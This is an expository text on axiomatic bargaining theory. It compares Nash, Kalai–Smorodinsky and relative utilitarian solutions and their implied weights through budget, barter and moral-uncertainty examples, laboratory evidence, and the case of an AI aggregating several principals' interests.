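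It is less clear whether the Nash solution is closer to the utilitarian solution or the KS solution. In *The Nash solution is more utilitarian than egalitarian* (2015), Rachmilevitch argued that it is biased towards utilitarianism. In 2023 Rachmilevitch proposed a test for dividing a pie of size 1 that can favour either side. The Nash solution equalises the two parties' ratios of marginal utility to utility. If the common ratio is below 1, the solution counts as closer to the utilitarian point, and if it is above 1, as closer to the egalitarian one. In the budget example the ratio is 1.5, so the Nash solution counts as closer to the KS solution. But marginal utility depends on the unit of the pie. Measuring the budget as 100 per cent instead of 1 lowers the ratio to 0.015 and reverses the result, so the test doesn't settle the question.

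Steinerberger (2026), in *A Metric on Solutions of the Bargaining Problem*, found that the Nash and KS solutions can be at most √5/6, or about 0.37, apart when both parties' fallbacks are 0 and their ideals are 1. This maximum occurs on the frontier described above with a corner at (0.5, 1), where the Nash solution is the corner and the KS solution is (2/3, 2/3). Steinerberger comments that the KS solution ignores party 2's advantage here and that the Nash solution perhaps overemphasises it. The Nash weights are 1/0.5 and 1/1, and the KS weights are 2/3 and 1/3. Both rules nevertheless give party 1 twice the weight of party 2, because both solutions lie on the same straight stretch of the frontier.

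Relative utilitarianism can be much further away, up to 0.71 from either rule. Suppose the frontier runs straight from (0, 1) to (1, 0.01). The utilities sum to 1 at the first end and 1.01 at the second, so relative utilitarianism gives party 1 its ideal and party 2 almost nothing. The Nash and KS solutions give each party about half. They imply a weight ratio of 0.99, against 1 for relative utilitarianism, so a 1 per cent difference in the weights changes a roughly even split into one where party 1 gets almost everything. Steinerberger compares party 1 to the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", who gets more out of everything than others do and so ends up with all of it.

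### Three or more parties

With three parties, the KS solution can give one of them a weight of zero. Suppose an AI with three principals can produce the utilities (1, 0, 1) or (0, 1, 1), any mixture of the two, and anything below them. The fallback is zero for everyone, and every party's ideal is 1. Parties 1 and 2 can't gain more than 1 in total, so the largest fraction of their ideals that all three can reach is a half, and the KS solution is (½, ½, ½). Party 3's utility could rise to 1 without lowering anyone else's, so this point maximizes a weighted sum of utilities only if party 3's weight is zero.

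The Kalai–Smorodinsky multipliers are ½, ½ and 0. Party 3's is zero because relaxing its constraint would not raise the common fraction, so the weighted sum is the same whether party 3 gets ½ or 1. The Nash solution is (½, ½, 1), with weights in the ratio 2:2:1. Party 3 has a smaller weight than the others because it gains more, but any positive weight is enough to rule out giving it ½ when it could get 1 without loss to the others.

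The same example shows why no change to the rule can keep all of its axioms. Goel and Krishnaswamy (2018), in *Implementing the Lexicographic Maxmin Bargaining Solution*, report that for three or more parties no solution is efficient, symmetric and monotonic. Adding the outcome (1, 1, 0) and its mixtures with the others makes the problem symmetric. The utilities add up to at most 2, so an efficient and symmetric rule must choose (2/3, 2/3, 2/3). The ideals have not changed, so monotonicity requires that the addition leaves nobody worse off. But efficiency required party 3 to have 1 before the addition, and it now has only 2/3.

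Imai's *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (1983) keeps efficiency and weakens monotonicity. The resulting lexicographic KS solution raises every party's fraction equally until some party can't gain more without another losing. It then fixes the fractions of the parties that can't gain and continues with the rest. In the example, parties 1 and 2 stop at a half and party 3 continues to 1. Driesen's *Bargaining, Conditional Consistency, and Weighted Lexicographic Kalai-Smorodinsky Solutions* (2016) gives the formal ordering behind the procedure. It ranks outcomes by their smallest fraction, then by their second-smallest if those are equal, and so on, with larger fractions ranking higher. Imai's monotonicity axiom protects a party only when the options open to the other parties, considered without it, stay the same. Adding (1, 1, 0) improves what parties 1 and 2 can have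 together, so the axiom doesn't apply to party 3.

The lexicographic version fixes the problem only when helping the third party takes nothing from the other two. Nakamura shows that it meets every axiom in a standard list except continuity. Suppose the example is changed so that raising party 3 from 0.5 to 1 lowers the other two by 0.005 each. The lexicographic KS solution then stays at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) instead of moving to (0.495, 0.495, 1), because it never lowers the smallest fraction for any gain elsewhere. Party 3's weight is positive, but only a fiftieth of each of the others'. The Nash solution chooses (0.495, 0.495, 1), where party 3's weight is about half of each of theirs. An AI that followed the lexicographic rule would therefore double one principal's gain or leave it unchanged depending on a loss to the others too small to measure.

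The KS solution also does not depend on how many parties want the same thing. Suppose ten parties want policy A, nine want B and one wants C, and each gets 1 from its favourite and 0 from the others. The KS solution chooses each policy with probability one third. The Nash solution chooses A, B and C with probabilities of 50, 45 and 5 per cent, and relative utilitarianism always chooses A. The total gain is 6.7 under KS, 9.1 under Nash and 10 under relative utilitarianism. Cao's ordering also fails in this example, because each supporter of B gets more under the Nash solution than under either other rule.

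*Balancing Fairness and Efficiency in an Optimization Model* (2020) describes a more extreme case, in which one party can't gain at all unless the others stay at the fallback, so the KS solution leaves everyone there. This can't happen if lotteries are available. Letting a randomly chosen party dictate the outcome gives each of n parties at least 1/n of its largest gain in expectation, so the KS solution does too.

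### One family of rules

Nakamura relates the Nash and KS solutions through a theorem about rules that are efficient, treat the parties alike, change smoothly with the problem and don't depend on the units of utility. The rules must also satisfy a weak version of Nash's independence axiom, which applies only when all parties have equal maximum utilities, both before and after options are removed. Nakamura proves that every such rule scores an outcome by a single symmetric function of the parties' utilities, each taken as a fraction of that party's maximum. The function doubles when all the fractions double. The average of the fractions gives relative utilitarianism, their geometric mean gives the Nash solution and their minimum gives the KS solution.

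In the simplest version of Nakamura's weighted products, an arbitrator scores each outcome with whichever acceptable exponents make its product smallest. If only equal exponents are acceptable, the result is the Nash solution. If all exponents are acceptable, the product is smallest when the whole exponent is on the party with the smallest fraction, and the result is the KS solution.

In the budget example, the rule gives the KS solution even when only a narrow range of exponents is acceptable. If principal 1's exponent can be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55, and the two exponents sum to 1, the rule gives principal 1 a share of 0.621. Widening the range to 0.447–0.553 lowers the share to 0.618, which is the KS solution, and widening it further changes nothing.

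The limit of 0.447 is principal 1's multiplier because the KS solution is an asymmetric Nash solution whose bargaining powers are the multipliers. A point with weights w is the asymmetric Nash solution with powers proportional to wᵢgᵢ, and at the KS solution wᵢgᵢ equals λᵢ times the common fraction. The shape of the frontier determines the powers λ₁ and λ₂.

### Gains or sacrifices

All of the rules so far measure what a party gains over its fallback. A party could equally measure how far it falls short of its ideal. Nalebuff, in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, describes a negotiation in which a partner 2,000 times the size of Nalebuff's company proposed to take $4 million of a $5 million saving. The partner argued that money mattered less to it, so it needed more to be equally happy. Nalebuff's side replied that, for the same reason, the partner could more easily give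 up the $4 million.

Nash's axioms don't settle this dispute, because they give different answers for gains and sacrifices. In Nalebuff's example, Abe and Bea divide a serving of broccoli. Bea wants all of it and Abe wants only two thirds, and each values every bit equally up to that point. The Nash solution gives each of them half. Applying the same axioms to sacrifices gives Abe a third and Bea two thirds, so each gives up half of the two thirds they both want. The KS solution gives Abe 0.4 of the serving, and relative utilitarianism gives him two thirds. All four divisions maximise the total amount of broccoli that goes to someone who wants it, so equal weights per serving fit them all and can't show who is right.

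On a curved frontier, measuring from the ideal point instead of the disagreement point changes the weights. Nash's proof replaces the frontier with its tangent line and takes the midpoint of that line, where weight times gain is equal for both parties. When we measure from the ideal point, the same step makes weight times sacrifice equal. In the budget example, principal 1 then gets 5/9 of the money, compared with 2/3 under the usual Nash solution. The sacrifices are 0.444 and 0.333, so principal 1's weight is 0.75 times principal 2's, down from 0.87.

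The KS solution and relative utilitarianism don't have this problem. The KS solution gives all parties the same fraction of their largest gain, so they also give up the same fraction. Relative utilitarianism maximises the sum of the fractions gained, which is the same as minimising the sum of the fractions given up. Nalebuff traces the trouble to Nash's independence axiom, which links a bargaining problem to larger ones that include options above a party's ideal or, in the case of sacrifices, below its fallback. In the broccoli example, the Nash solution treats Abe as if he wanted the whole serving, so he gets credit for giving up a third that he doesn't want.

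Nalebuff therefore applies the axiom only when the ideals stay the same and no option is below a fallback, so losing a party's best option may change the agreement. Under this restricted axiom, the other standard axioms and a continuity condition, any two-party solution must lie between relative utilitarianism and the KS solution. The usual Nash solution is always in this range. The version based on sacrifices is outside it in both examples, since it gives principal 1 and Abe less than the KS solution does.

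Two further axioms each select one end of the range. If a symmetric problem may have several equally good solutions, the result is relative utilitarianism. If a party that receives a benefit must return an equal amount when the giver loses nothing, counting both what it gives and what it sacrifices, the result is the KS solution. Nalebuff defends the second axiom by pointing out that such a benefit depends on both parties. Abe can give up beets without losing anything only if he doesn't like them, and Bea benefits from the beets only if she does.

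Experiments don't clearly favour equal gains or equal sacrifices. Nalebuff cites a 1974 experiment by Nydegger and Owen in which people divided tokens of unequal value and came closer to equal sacrifices than to equal gains. In a game that Roth and Malouf ran in 1979, eight of nine pairs chose equal or nearly equal gains. Steinerberger cites a more recent experiment by Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello, in which people preferred something closer to the KS solution than to the Nash solution.

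## What happens to the weights when a party's fallback changes

A party with a better fallback usually gets a better agreement, and its weight changes with the agreement. A fallback here is what a party would actually have without a deal, such as money it already holds or an offer from somebody else. Parties can also choose threats to bargain harder, which raises separate problems.

### The Nash response

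Let r = w₁/w₂ be the ratio of the weights at the Nash solution. Each principal's weight is one over their gain, so r = g₂/g₁. r also equals the steepness of the frontier at that point. Let κ be the frontier's curvature, the rate at which the steepness rises as principal 1's utility rises, so κ = 0 for a straight frontier.

Suppose principal 1's fallback d₁ rises by a small amount ε, and principal 1's utility at the agreement rises by h in response. Before and after the change, principal 2's gain must equal the steepness times principal 1's gain. Principal 2's gain falls by rh. The steepness rises by κh, and principal 1's gain changes by h − ε, so their product changes by κhg₁ + r(h − ε). Setting the two changes equal gives

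−rh = κg₁h + r(h − ε), so h = ε × r/(2r + κg₁).

Principal 1's utility therefore rises by r/(2r + κg₁) per unit of d₁, and r rises by κ times that amount. The rise in utility is at most half the improvement in the fallback. Principal 2's utility rises by the same fraction per unit of d₂.

The weights change by less than the formula w = 1/g would give if the agreement stayed where it was, in which case principal 1's gain would fall by ε and r would rise by εr/g₁. The agreement moves, raising principal 1's utility and lowering principal 2's, and both changes offset part of the rise in r. The actual rise is κg₁/(2r + κg₁) times εr/g₁.

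At the Nash solution of the budget example, r = 0.866, κ = 1.299 and g₁ = 0.667. Principal 1's payoff therefore rises by a third of any small improvement in its fallback. r rises by 0.43 per unit of improvement, a third of the 1.30 from the naive calculation.

### The budget with better fallbacks

The table shows larger changes. A fallback of 0.4 for principal 1 means it keeps 40 per cent of the budget if the talks fail. Principal 2 gets a utility of 0.4 from 16 per cent of the budget, because √0.16 = 0.4.

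| Fallbacks | Nash utilities | Nash weights | KS utilities | KS weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.667 and 0.577 | 0.464 and 0.536 | 0.618 and 0.618 | 0.447 and 0.553 |
| 0.4 and 0 | 0.800 and 0.447 | 0.528 and 0.472 | 0.771 and 0.479 | 0.511 and 0.489 |
| 0 and 0.4 | 0.473 and 0.726 | 0.408 and 0.592 | 0.464 and 0.732 | 0.406 and 0.594 |

In the second row, both rules give principal 1 the 40 per cent it has anyway and divide the other 60 per cent in the same proportions as they divided the whole budget before. Principal 1 gets two thirds of that 60 per cent under Nash and 61.8 per cent of it under KS. The proportions stay the same because principal 2 gets √0.6 times as much utility from any fraction of the smaller budget as from the same fraction of the full one, and rescaling a party's utility does not change the division under either rule.

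Calculating the weights from the new fallback but the old agreement would cause a large error here. Principal 1's gain would be 0.267, and the weights would be 0.684 and 0.316. An AI that maximised the weighted sum with these weights would give principal 1 about 95 per cent of the budget instead of 80.

A fallback guarantee worth 16 per cent of the budget raises Principal 2's share under Nash from 33 to 53 per cent, an increase of 20 percentage points, which is more than the guarantee. Principal 2 is risk-averse, so the first part of the budget gives it most of its utility. With that part guaranteed, it has much less to lose if the talks fail.

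Under the KS solution, a better fallback for one party also lowers the other party's ideal. If principal 1 must get at least 0.4, principal 2 can get at most √0.6, or 0.775, down from 1. If we moved only the fallback and left principal 2's ideal at 1, principal 1's utility would rise from 0.618 to 0.718. The lower ideal raises it further, to 0.771, which accounts for about a third of the total increase.

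The KS weights are λᵢ/(aᵢ − dᵢ). When principal 1's fallback improves, the multipliers λ stay at 0.447 and 0.553, and the weights change only because the largest possible gains, aᵢ − dᵢ, shrink from 1 to 0.6 for principal 1 and from 1 to 0.775 for principal 2. When principal 2's fallback improves instead, principal 1's ideal falls to 0.84 and the multipliers also change.

### Flat frontiers and corners

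On a flat frontier κ is zero, so a better fallback raises a party's payoff by half of the improvement and does not change the weights. Suppose two principals who value money linearly divide $100. With fallbacks of zero, they get $50 each. If principal 1's fallback rises to $40, the Nash solution splits the remaining $60 equally, so principal 1 gets $70 and principal 2 gets $30. Each gains $30 over their fallback, so their weights are equal, as before. The KS solution is the same because each principal's largest possible gain is $60.

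On a flat frontier, the weights don't reflect unequal fallbacks or unequal powers, and here they stay the same despite a shift of a fifth of the money. Flat frontiers are common because parties can often pay each other in money. *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* explains that both rules then maximise the total surplus and split it equally. The fallbacks determine how much of the total counts as surplus.

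An observer can't tell from one agreement whether a party's large share comes from a good fallback or from high bargaining power. Someone who wrongly assumed that both fallbacks were zero would infer bargaining powers of 0.7 and 0.3 from the $70 and $30. In the budget example, principal 1's share of 80 per cent would similarly suggest a bargaining power of two thirds.

Corners have the opposite effect, changing the weights while the payoffs stay the same. In Nash's barter example, Bill's weight is 0.42 of Jack's, and any ratio from a third to a half gives the same trade. Suppose another boy offers Bill a swap worth 2 units to him. Bill's gain from trading with Jack falls from 12 to 10 and his relative weight rises to 5/10, or a half, but the trade is the same. The naive calculation, which holds the outcome fixed, is exactly right here. If the outside offer is worth 4, the ratio is still a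 half, but Bill now keeps the ball with a probability of one half.

### Three or more parties

William Thomson (1987), in *Monotonicity of bargaining solutions with respect to the disagreement point*, studied how the best-known solutions respond when one party's fallback rises and everything else stays the same. Bossert reports that Thomson showed the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and egalitarian solutions all raise that party's payoff or leave it unchanged.

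For the Nash solution, the proof is short and works for any number of parties. Let u₁ and u₁′ be party 1's utilities before and after its fallback rises from d₁ to d₁′, and let P and P′ be the products of the other parties' gains at the two agreements. The old agreement maximises the old product and the new agreement maximises the new one, so

(u₁ − d₁)P ≥ (u₁′ − d₁)P′ and (u₁′ − d₁′)P′ ≥ (u₁ − d₁′)P.

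Multiplying the two inequalities and cancelling P and P′ leaves (u₁′ − u₁)(d₁′ − d₁) ≥ 0, so party 1's utility cannot fall. (If the old agreement gave party 1 less than its new fallback, the result is immediate.)

The barter example shows that a party's payoff need not rise when its fallback improves. Zvi Livne proposed the stricter requirement that it must rise, and Rachmilevitch uses a version of this requirement in place of Kalai and Smorodinsky's monotonicity axiom to characterise the KS solution. Rachmilevitch's version applies only when the parties can't all have their ideals at once. With two parties, the KS solution then always moves, because a better fallback shifts the line from the fallback to the ideal point, whereas the Nash solution can stay at a corner of the feasible set.

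Thomson's second question was whether the party with the better fallback is the only one to gain. With two parties, it must be, since a move along the frontier that helps one party hurts the other. With three parties, another party can gain too. Suppose an AI divides a budget between project A, which principals 1 and 2 both want, and project B, which only principal 3 wants. If A gets share x, the utilities are x, x and 1 − x. With fallbacks of zero, the Nash solution gives two thirds of the budget to A. If principal 1's fallback rises to 0.4, A's share rises to 0.757, and principal 2 gains as much utility as principal 1.

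The weights change from 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 to 0.34, 0.16 and 0.5. Principal 2's weight falls by more than a third even though its payoff rises, because principal 1 now does some of the bargaining that previously depended on principal 2's weight. The lexicographic KS solution behaves similarly and raises A's share from 0.5 to 0.7.

We could require that a better fallback for one party hurt every other party. *Disagreement point axioms and the egalitarian bargaining solution* (2011) proves that this requirement and some further axioms lead to the weighted egalitarian solutions, which keep the parties' gains in fixed proportions. These solutions depend on a common unit for utilities, and in the example they are also wasteful. With equal proportions, A's share rises to 0.7 and each principal gains 0.3. Principal 2 then gets a utility of 0.3, although project A could give it 0.7 without making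 anyone worse off.

Several parties' fallbacks can also change together. *Characterizing the Nash and Raiffa Bargaining Solutions by Disagreement Point Axioms* bases a characterisation of the Nash solution on the fact that the solution does not change when the fallback point moves straight towards it. Such a move shrinks every gain by the same proportion, so all the weights grow by the same factor and their ratios stay the same. In the budget example, if an interim arrangement gives each principal half of its Nash utility while the talks continue, the final agreement is still (0.667, 0.577).

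The KS solution lacks this property. If the interim arrangement gives each principal half of its KS utility, or 0.309, principal 2's ideal falls to 0.831 and principal 1's only to 0.905. Principal 1's final utility then rises from 0.618 to 0.640. Principals who use the KS rule therefore have a reason to argue about interim arrangements, even ones that give each principal the same fraction of its expected final utility.

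All of these results assume that every party must agree. *Legislative Bargaining with Heterogeneous Disagreement Values* (Miller, Montero and Vanberg, 2017) shows that, in its model, a better fallback always raises a party's expected payoff under unanimity but can lower that payoff under any weaker majority rule. A party with a good fallback wants more in return for its vote, so others may form a coalition without it. An AI that needs only most of its principals to approve a policy therefore can't assume that a good fallback helps the principal who has it.

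### Do people respond to fallbacks as predicted?

When two risk-neutral people divide a sum of money, the frontier is a straight line, and the Nash and KS solutions give the same division. One more dollar in a person's own fallback raises that person's payoff by 50 cents, and one more dollar in the other person's fallback lowers it by 50 cents. The sizes of these effects add up to 1, which economists can compare with behaviour in laboratory experiments.

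In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?*, Anbarci and Feltovich (2013) had people bargain over a known sum with a series of opponents. In each round the computer drew new fallbacks, between 5 and 45 per cent of the sum, and showed both players the two amounts. Some pairs played the Nash demand game, in which each player makes one demand without seeing the other's. If the demands add up to no more than the sum, the players get what they asked for, and otherwise they get their fallbacks. Other pairs could exchange offers freely until time ran out.

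People responded to both fallbacks only about half as much as theory predicts. The combined effect was about 0.4 in the demand game and 0.6 with free offers. For fallbacks of 45 and 5 per cent, the Nash solution is a 70–30 split, whereas a combined effect of 0.6 implies about 62–38. The response stayed weak in later rounds and with moderately different stakes.

Risk aversion can't explain this result. Anbarci and Feltovich show that the combined effect is exactly 1 with constant absolute risk aversion and at least 1 with constant relative risk aversion, which principal 2 has in the budget example. If principal 2 is sure of 12.5 per cent of the budget when the talks fail, the Nash solution splits the money equally. Raising principal 1's fallback by one percentage point then raises principal 1's share by 0.4 points, and raising principal 2's fallback by the same amount lowers it by 0.8, so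 the combined effect is 1.2.

Unequal bargaining power doesn't explain the data either. If one player always gets a fraction θ of the surplus, one more dollar in that player's own fallback raises their payoff by 1 − θ dollars, and one more in the opponent's lowers it by θ dollars, so the sizes of the two effects still add up to 1. To fit the data, the power of the player with the better fallback would have to shrink as the gap between the fallbacks grows. A simple model in which people also care about the other player's payoff did explain the main results.

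Bargainers seem strongly drawn to equal splits, so Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), in *How fully do people exploit their bargaining position?*, ran a second experiment in which an equal split would sometimes give one player less than their fallback. The 176 participants earned their fallbacks by turning letters into numbers, at 15 pence a word, and then bargained over £10. Some had longer words to encode than others, so the fallbacks were usually unequal, and in about a quarter of the pairs one player's fallback was more than £5. The table gives the combined effects in pairs that reached an agreement.

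| Game | Both fallbacks at most half | One fallback above half |
|---|---|---|
| Single demand | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Free offers | 0.68 | 0.87 |

When neither fallback was above half of the money, 54 per cent of agreements in the demand game and 42 per cent of those with free offers were equal splits. When one fallback was above half, the figures fell to 5 and 8 per cent. Equal splits are also attractive in the demand game because players cannot communicate and have to guess what the other will ask for, and half is the obvious guess. Only the estimate of 0.87 is statistically compatible with full response, and its confidence interval starts at 0.72, so the true response may still be a fair amount less than full.

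People may also hesitate to use an advantage that they got by luck. Feltovich (2019), in *Is earned bargaining power more fully exploited?*, compared players who earned their fallbacks through a task with players who did the same task but got random fallbacks. Those who earned them responded more to changes in their bargaining position. This matters for an AI's principals because they can get their fallbacks in very different ways. People may accept that a saver should gain more from a joint project than a spender, but object if the same advantage comes from happening to own something valuable.

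*When Norms are Abandoned* (Pham, Jiang and Kamijo, 2025) reports another experiment with earned fallbacks, involving 114 students. Each student's fallback was also their contribution to a shared pot, and the students could compare three rules: equal payoffs, equal gains over the fallbacks, and payoffs in proportion to contributions. With a pot of 2,000 yen and contributions of 400 and 100, the higher contributor gets 1,000, 1,150 or 1,600 yen respectively. Nash and KS both prescribe equal gains here, and it was the nearest of the three rules for 46 per cent of the demands in the demand game and 52 per cent of the deals with free offers. These results fit the theory better than the earlier ones, but equal gains always lies between the other two rules, so any compromise between them is likely to land near it.

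*On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining* (Navarro and Veszteg, 2020) provides the strongest evidence against the Nash and KS rules. The experiment put 210 participants in Paris and Tokyo through 12 bargaining situations. Each pair had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens and could make offers and chat freely. The hens on each farm laid one or two eggs, which earned real money, and some farms paid a heavy tax on large earnings. The number of hens each player would get without an agreement also varied. The most frequent agreement gave both players the same earnings, and the Nash and KS solutions predicted the data poorly.

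Some players accepted less than their fallback for the sake of equality, but fewer did so when they had more to lose. In one situation, the first player's hens laid two eggs each and the second player's laid one, and the fallbacks were 90 and 30 hens. The first player could therefore earn 180 without an agreement, while equal earnings would give each player 100. Just over half of the agreements in this situation left a player below the fallback. In another situation, the stronger player would have lost 62 per cent of the fallback under equal earnings, and only 18 per cent of the agreements left a player below the fallback.

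In 64 per cent of the pairs that failed to agree, the player with the worse fallback refused to earn less than the other, even when the offer was better than no deal. Navarro and Veszteg found that the best predictor on average was the "deal-me-out" rule. Under this rule, the players split the earnings equally unless that would leave one of them below their fallback, in which case that player gets exactly the fallback and the other gets the rest.

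Under deal-me-out, a principal's fallback has no effect until it exceeds an equal share, after which the principal receives exactly its fallback. If two principals divide $100 and principal 1's fallback rises from $0 to $40, the split stays at $50 each. If it rises to $60, principal 1 gets $60, compared with $80 under Nash and KS. Principals who think about fallbacks this way would see a Nash split as rewarding an advantage that should not count.

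## What happens to the weights when the available options change

Adding or removing options can change the parties' weights even when every fallback stays the same. Some of these changes move the Nash solution but not the Kalai–Smorodinsky (KS) solution, and others do the reverse.

### More options and a higher weight, but a worse result

Kalai and Smorodinsky objected to the Nash solution with an example. Two parties have fallbacks of 0, and the frontier runs in straight lines from (0, 1) to (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 0). New options then move the frontier outwards, so that it runs from (0, 1) to (1, 0.7) and drops straight down to (1, 0). Each party's ideal is 1 before and after. For any utility party 1 demands, party 2 can now have at least as much as before, and more whenever that demand is above 0.

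| Options | Nash utilities | Nash weights | KS utilities | KS weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner at (0.75, 0.75) | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.75 | party 1's anywhere from 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Corner at (1, 0.7) | 1 and 0.7 | 0.412 and 0.588 | 0.769 and 0.769 | 0.231 and 0.769 |

Under the Nash solution, party 2's utility falls from 0.75 to 0.7, which raises its weight from 0.5 to 0.588 because the weight is one over the gain. According to the summary in *Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution to Bargaining Problems* (2015), party 2 has good reason to demand more after the expansion than before.

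Under the KS solution both parties gain, and party 2's weight is higher still, at 0.769, because the new frontier has a shallow slope where giving party 2 one more unit takes about 3.3 units from party 1. Since party 2 loses with a weight of 0.588 but gains with a weight of 0.769, party 2 can't tell from the weight alone whether the new options are beneficial.

Compared with the Nash solution, party 2 gains only 0.069 under KS, while party 1 loses 0.231. To reach the KS solution of (0.769, 0.769), an AI would have to choose the new policy with a probability of 77 per cent and otherwise choose party 2's favourite policy, which gives party 1 nothing.

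Party 2 would also lose under any fixed weights that select the old corner. Under such weights, party 1's weight is at least a third of party 2's, and on the new frontier any ratio above 0.3 selects (1, 0.7).

### Fewer options

The regulation that caps principal 1's share of the budget at 70 per cent does the opposite, moving the KS solution and leaving the Nash solution and its weights unchanged. The KS condition becomes u₁/0.7 = √(1−u₁), and 12 per cent of the budget moves to principal 2. Principal 1's utility drops from 0.618 to 0.497 and its weight from 0.447 to 0.413, while principal 2's utility rises from 0.618 to 0.709.

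The same example in reverse shows that KS can make a party worse off when options grow. Lifting the cap only adds options, but it lowers principal 2's utility from 0.709 to 0.618. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, explains that KS fails strong monotonicity, the requirement that no expansion ever hurt anyone, because the solution depends on the ideal point. Lifting the cap raises principal 1's ideal, so the weaker monotonicity axiom of Kalai and Smorodinsky does not protect principal 2.

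### The dispute over the two axioms

Thomson (2022), in *On the axiomatic theory of bargaining*, calls Nash's axiom of independence of irrelevant alternatives "contraction independence" because the usual name prejudges whether the alternatives are irrelevant. Thomson reports that Nash had misgivings about the axiom by 1953, and that Luce and Raiffa criticised it in 1957 because a contraction can be biased in favour of one party. Nakada and Nakamura (2025), in *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions*, quote an earlier version of the objection, in which Thomson asks about a party that loses options, "why should the compromise be prevented from moving against him?"

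A cap of two thirds illustrates the objection. It removes every division that gives principal 1 more than the Nash solution does, but the Nash solution doesn't change. Principal 1 then gets its best possible utility, while principal 2 gets 58 per cent of its own. The KS solution would give each principal 72 per cent of its best possible utility.

*Independence and Implementation* (2011) quotes Thomson's account of Nash's reply, which is that bargainers seldom know which options are available, and that a compromise competes only with similar ones. Comparing nearby options is enough when the feasible set is convex, because a point whose Nash product beats that of all nearby points then beats every other point too. An AI can therefore check a proposed agreement without knowing the far ends of the frontier. But the KS solution requires knowing each party's best possible outcome, which may be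 an extreme policy that nobody has studied closely. If an AI using KS wrongly believed that principal 1 could get at most 0.7, principal 1 would lose as much as it did from the regulation.

Nash's axiom thus protects the parties against accidents in how the options are listed, while the monotonicity axiom protects a party from losing when cooperation becomes more productive. Kıbrıs points out that different applications can call for different axioms. If one side compiled the list, that is a reason to prefer Nash's axiom. If the list is complete and the options have really improved, as in the 1975 example, party 2's complaint is hard to answer.

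Rachmilevitch's *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions* describes a compromise that first gives each party the smaller of its Nash and KS utilities and then applies KS to what remains. It doesn't give both protections. After the 1975 expansion it gives (0.885, 0.735), so party 2 still loses, though less than under Nash. In the budget example, the cap lowers principal 1's utility from 0.643 to 0.584.

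Rachmilevitch also notes that the egalitarian solution satisfies both axioms. It gives (0.769, 0.769) after the 1975 expansion and (0.618, 0.618) in the budget example with or without the cap. Kıbrıs adds that no expansion hurts anyone under this rule. But the rule needs a common unit of utility, so the axioms conflict only for those who refuse to compare the parties' utilities directly.

Nakada and Nakamura raise a different objection to Nash's axiom, for rules that can accept several outcomes. Suppose a rule accepts both an equal outcome E and an unequal outcome U with a higher total because nobody can rank them. A new outcome then becomes available that is better than E for everyone but still hard to compare with U. It seems reasonable to drop E and accept U and the new outcome. But the set-valued form of Nash's axiom forbids this, because E and U were both acceptable before, so if U is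 still acceptable, E must be too.

Their weaker axioms lead to rules that reject an outcome only if another is clearly better, for example if it scores higher on every one of several weighted Nash products. If an arbitrator dividing the budget thinks principal 1's bargaining power is between 0.45 and 0.55, such a rule accepts any share from 62 to 71 per cent. The cap removes only the top of this range.

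### Options that nobody would choose

Even critics of Nash's axiom can accept a weaker one, that adding or removing Pareto-dominated options should not change the choice. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) find this compelling in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, which treats moral theories as bargainers and a person's degree of belief in each theory as its bargaining power. In this setting, an option is Pareto-dominated if another is better for at least one theory and worse for none. In their example, Abdullah runs a grant programme and divides his belief between two versions of utilitarianism, one that counts all sentient creatures and one that counts only humans.

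| Application | Value if all species count | Value if only humans count |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research on rats | −50 | 0 |

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt think Abdullah should decide as if nobody had proposed the rat experiments, which are not a serious contender. If the fallback is fixed, the Nash and KS solutions both guarantee that the proposal doesn't affect his decision. KS does so because each theory's ideal depends only on the frontier and the fallback.

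Moral theories have no obvious fallback, however, since nothing happens when they fail to agree. One natural proposal sets each theory's fallback at its worst available outcome, but then a dominated option can change the result. Suppose Abdullah believes equally in the two theories. Without the rat experiments, the worst outcomes are 10 and 0, and the Nash solution selects the disease programme. Adding the experiments, which the all-species theory strongly opposes, lowers that theory's fallback to −50. Its gain from every other grant is then much larger, so its weight falls from 0.64 to 0.14 and the Nash solution selects the cash transfers instead.

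Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest setting the fallback at each theory's worst outcome on the Pareto frontier, so that dominated options have no influence. They note that the same change is needed in rules that equalise the spread of each theory's values and then add them up. But this fallback still depends on efficient options that nobody chose. If the charity behind the cash transfers withdraws its application, the worst frontier value for the all-species theory rises from 10 to 15. The Nash solution then switches from funding the disease programme for certain to tossing a coin between it and the leaflets. If the fallback is instead to fund nothing, with a value of 0 for both theories, the Nash solution funds the disease programme in all these cases. Nash's axiom therefore guarantees independence from unchosen options only if the fallback comes from outside the list of options.

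### Risk aversion

A change in a party's attitude to risk changes the feasible set of utilities even though the physical options stay the same. Kıbrıs gives the example of a country negotiating its import tariff while joining the European Union. If both sides are risk-neutral, the Nash and KS solutions both set the tariff at 0.5, halfway between the two sides' preferred tariffs. If the candidate country's utility is the square root of the tariff, the Nash tariff is 0.33 and the KS tariff is 0.38. These are also principal 2's shares in the budget example, which has the same frontier.

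Kihlstrom, Roth and Schmeidler proved in 1981 that when outcomes are certain, as they are here, a party does better under either rule against a more risk-averse opponent. The table shows how much principal 2 loses as it becomes more risk-averse while principal 1 stays risk-neutral.

| Principal 2's utility from share y | Nash share | Nash weight | KS share | KS weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y | 50% | 0.500 | 50% | 0.500 |
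| y^0.5 | 33% | 0.536 | 38% | 0.553 |
| y^0.25 | 20% | 0.545 | 28% | 0.603 |
| y^0.1 | 9% | 0.536 | 16% | 0.664 |

Principal 2 loses more under Nash than under KS, and its weight is always at least a half. Between the second row and the last, its Nash share falls from 33 to 9 per cent while its weight stays the same to three decimal places.

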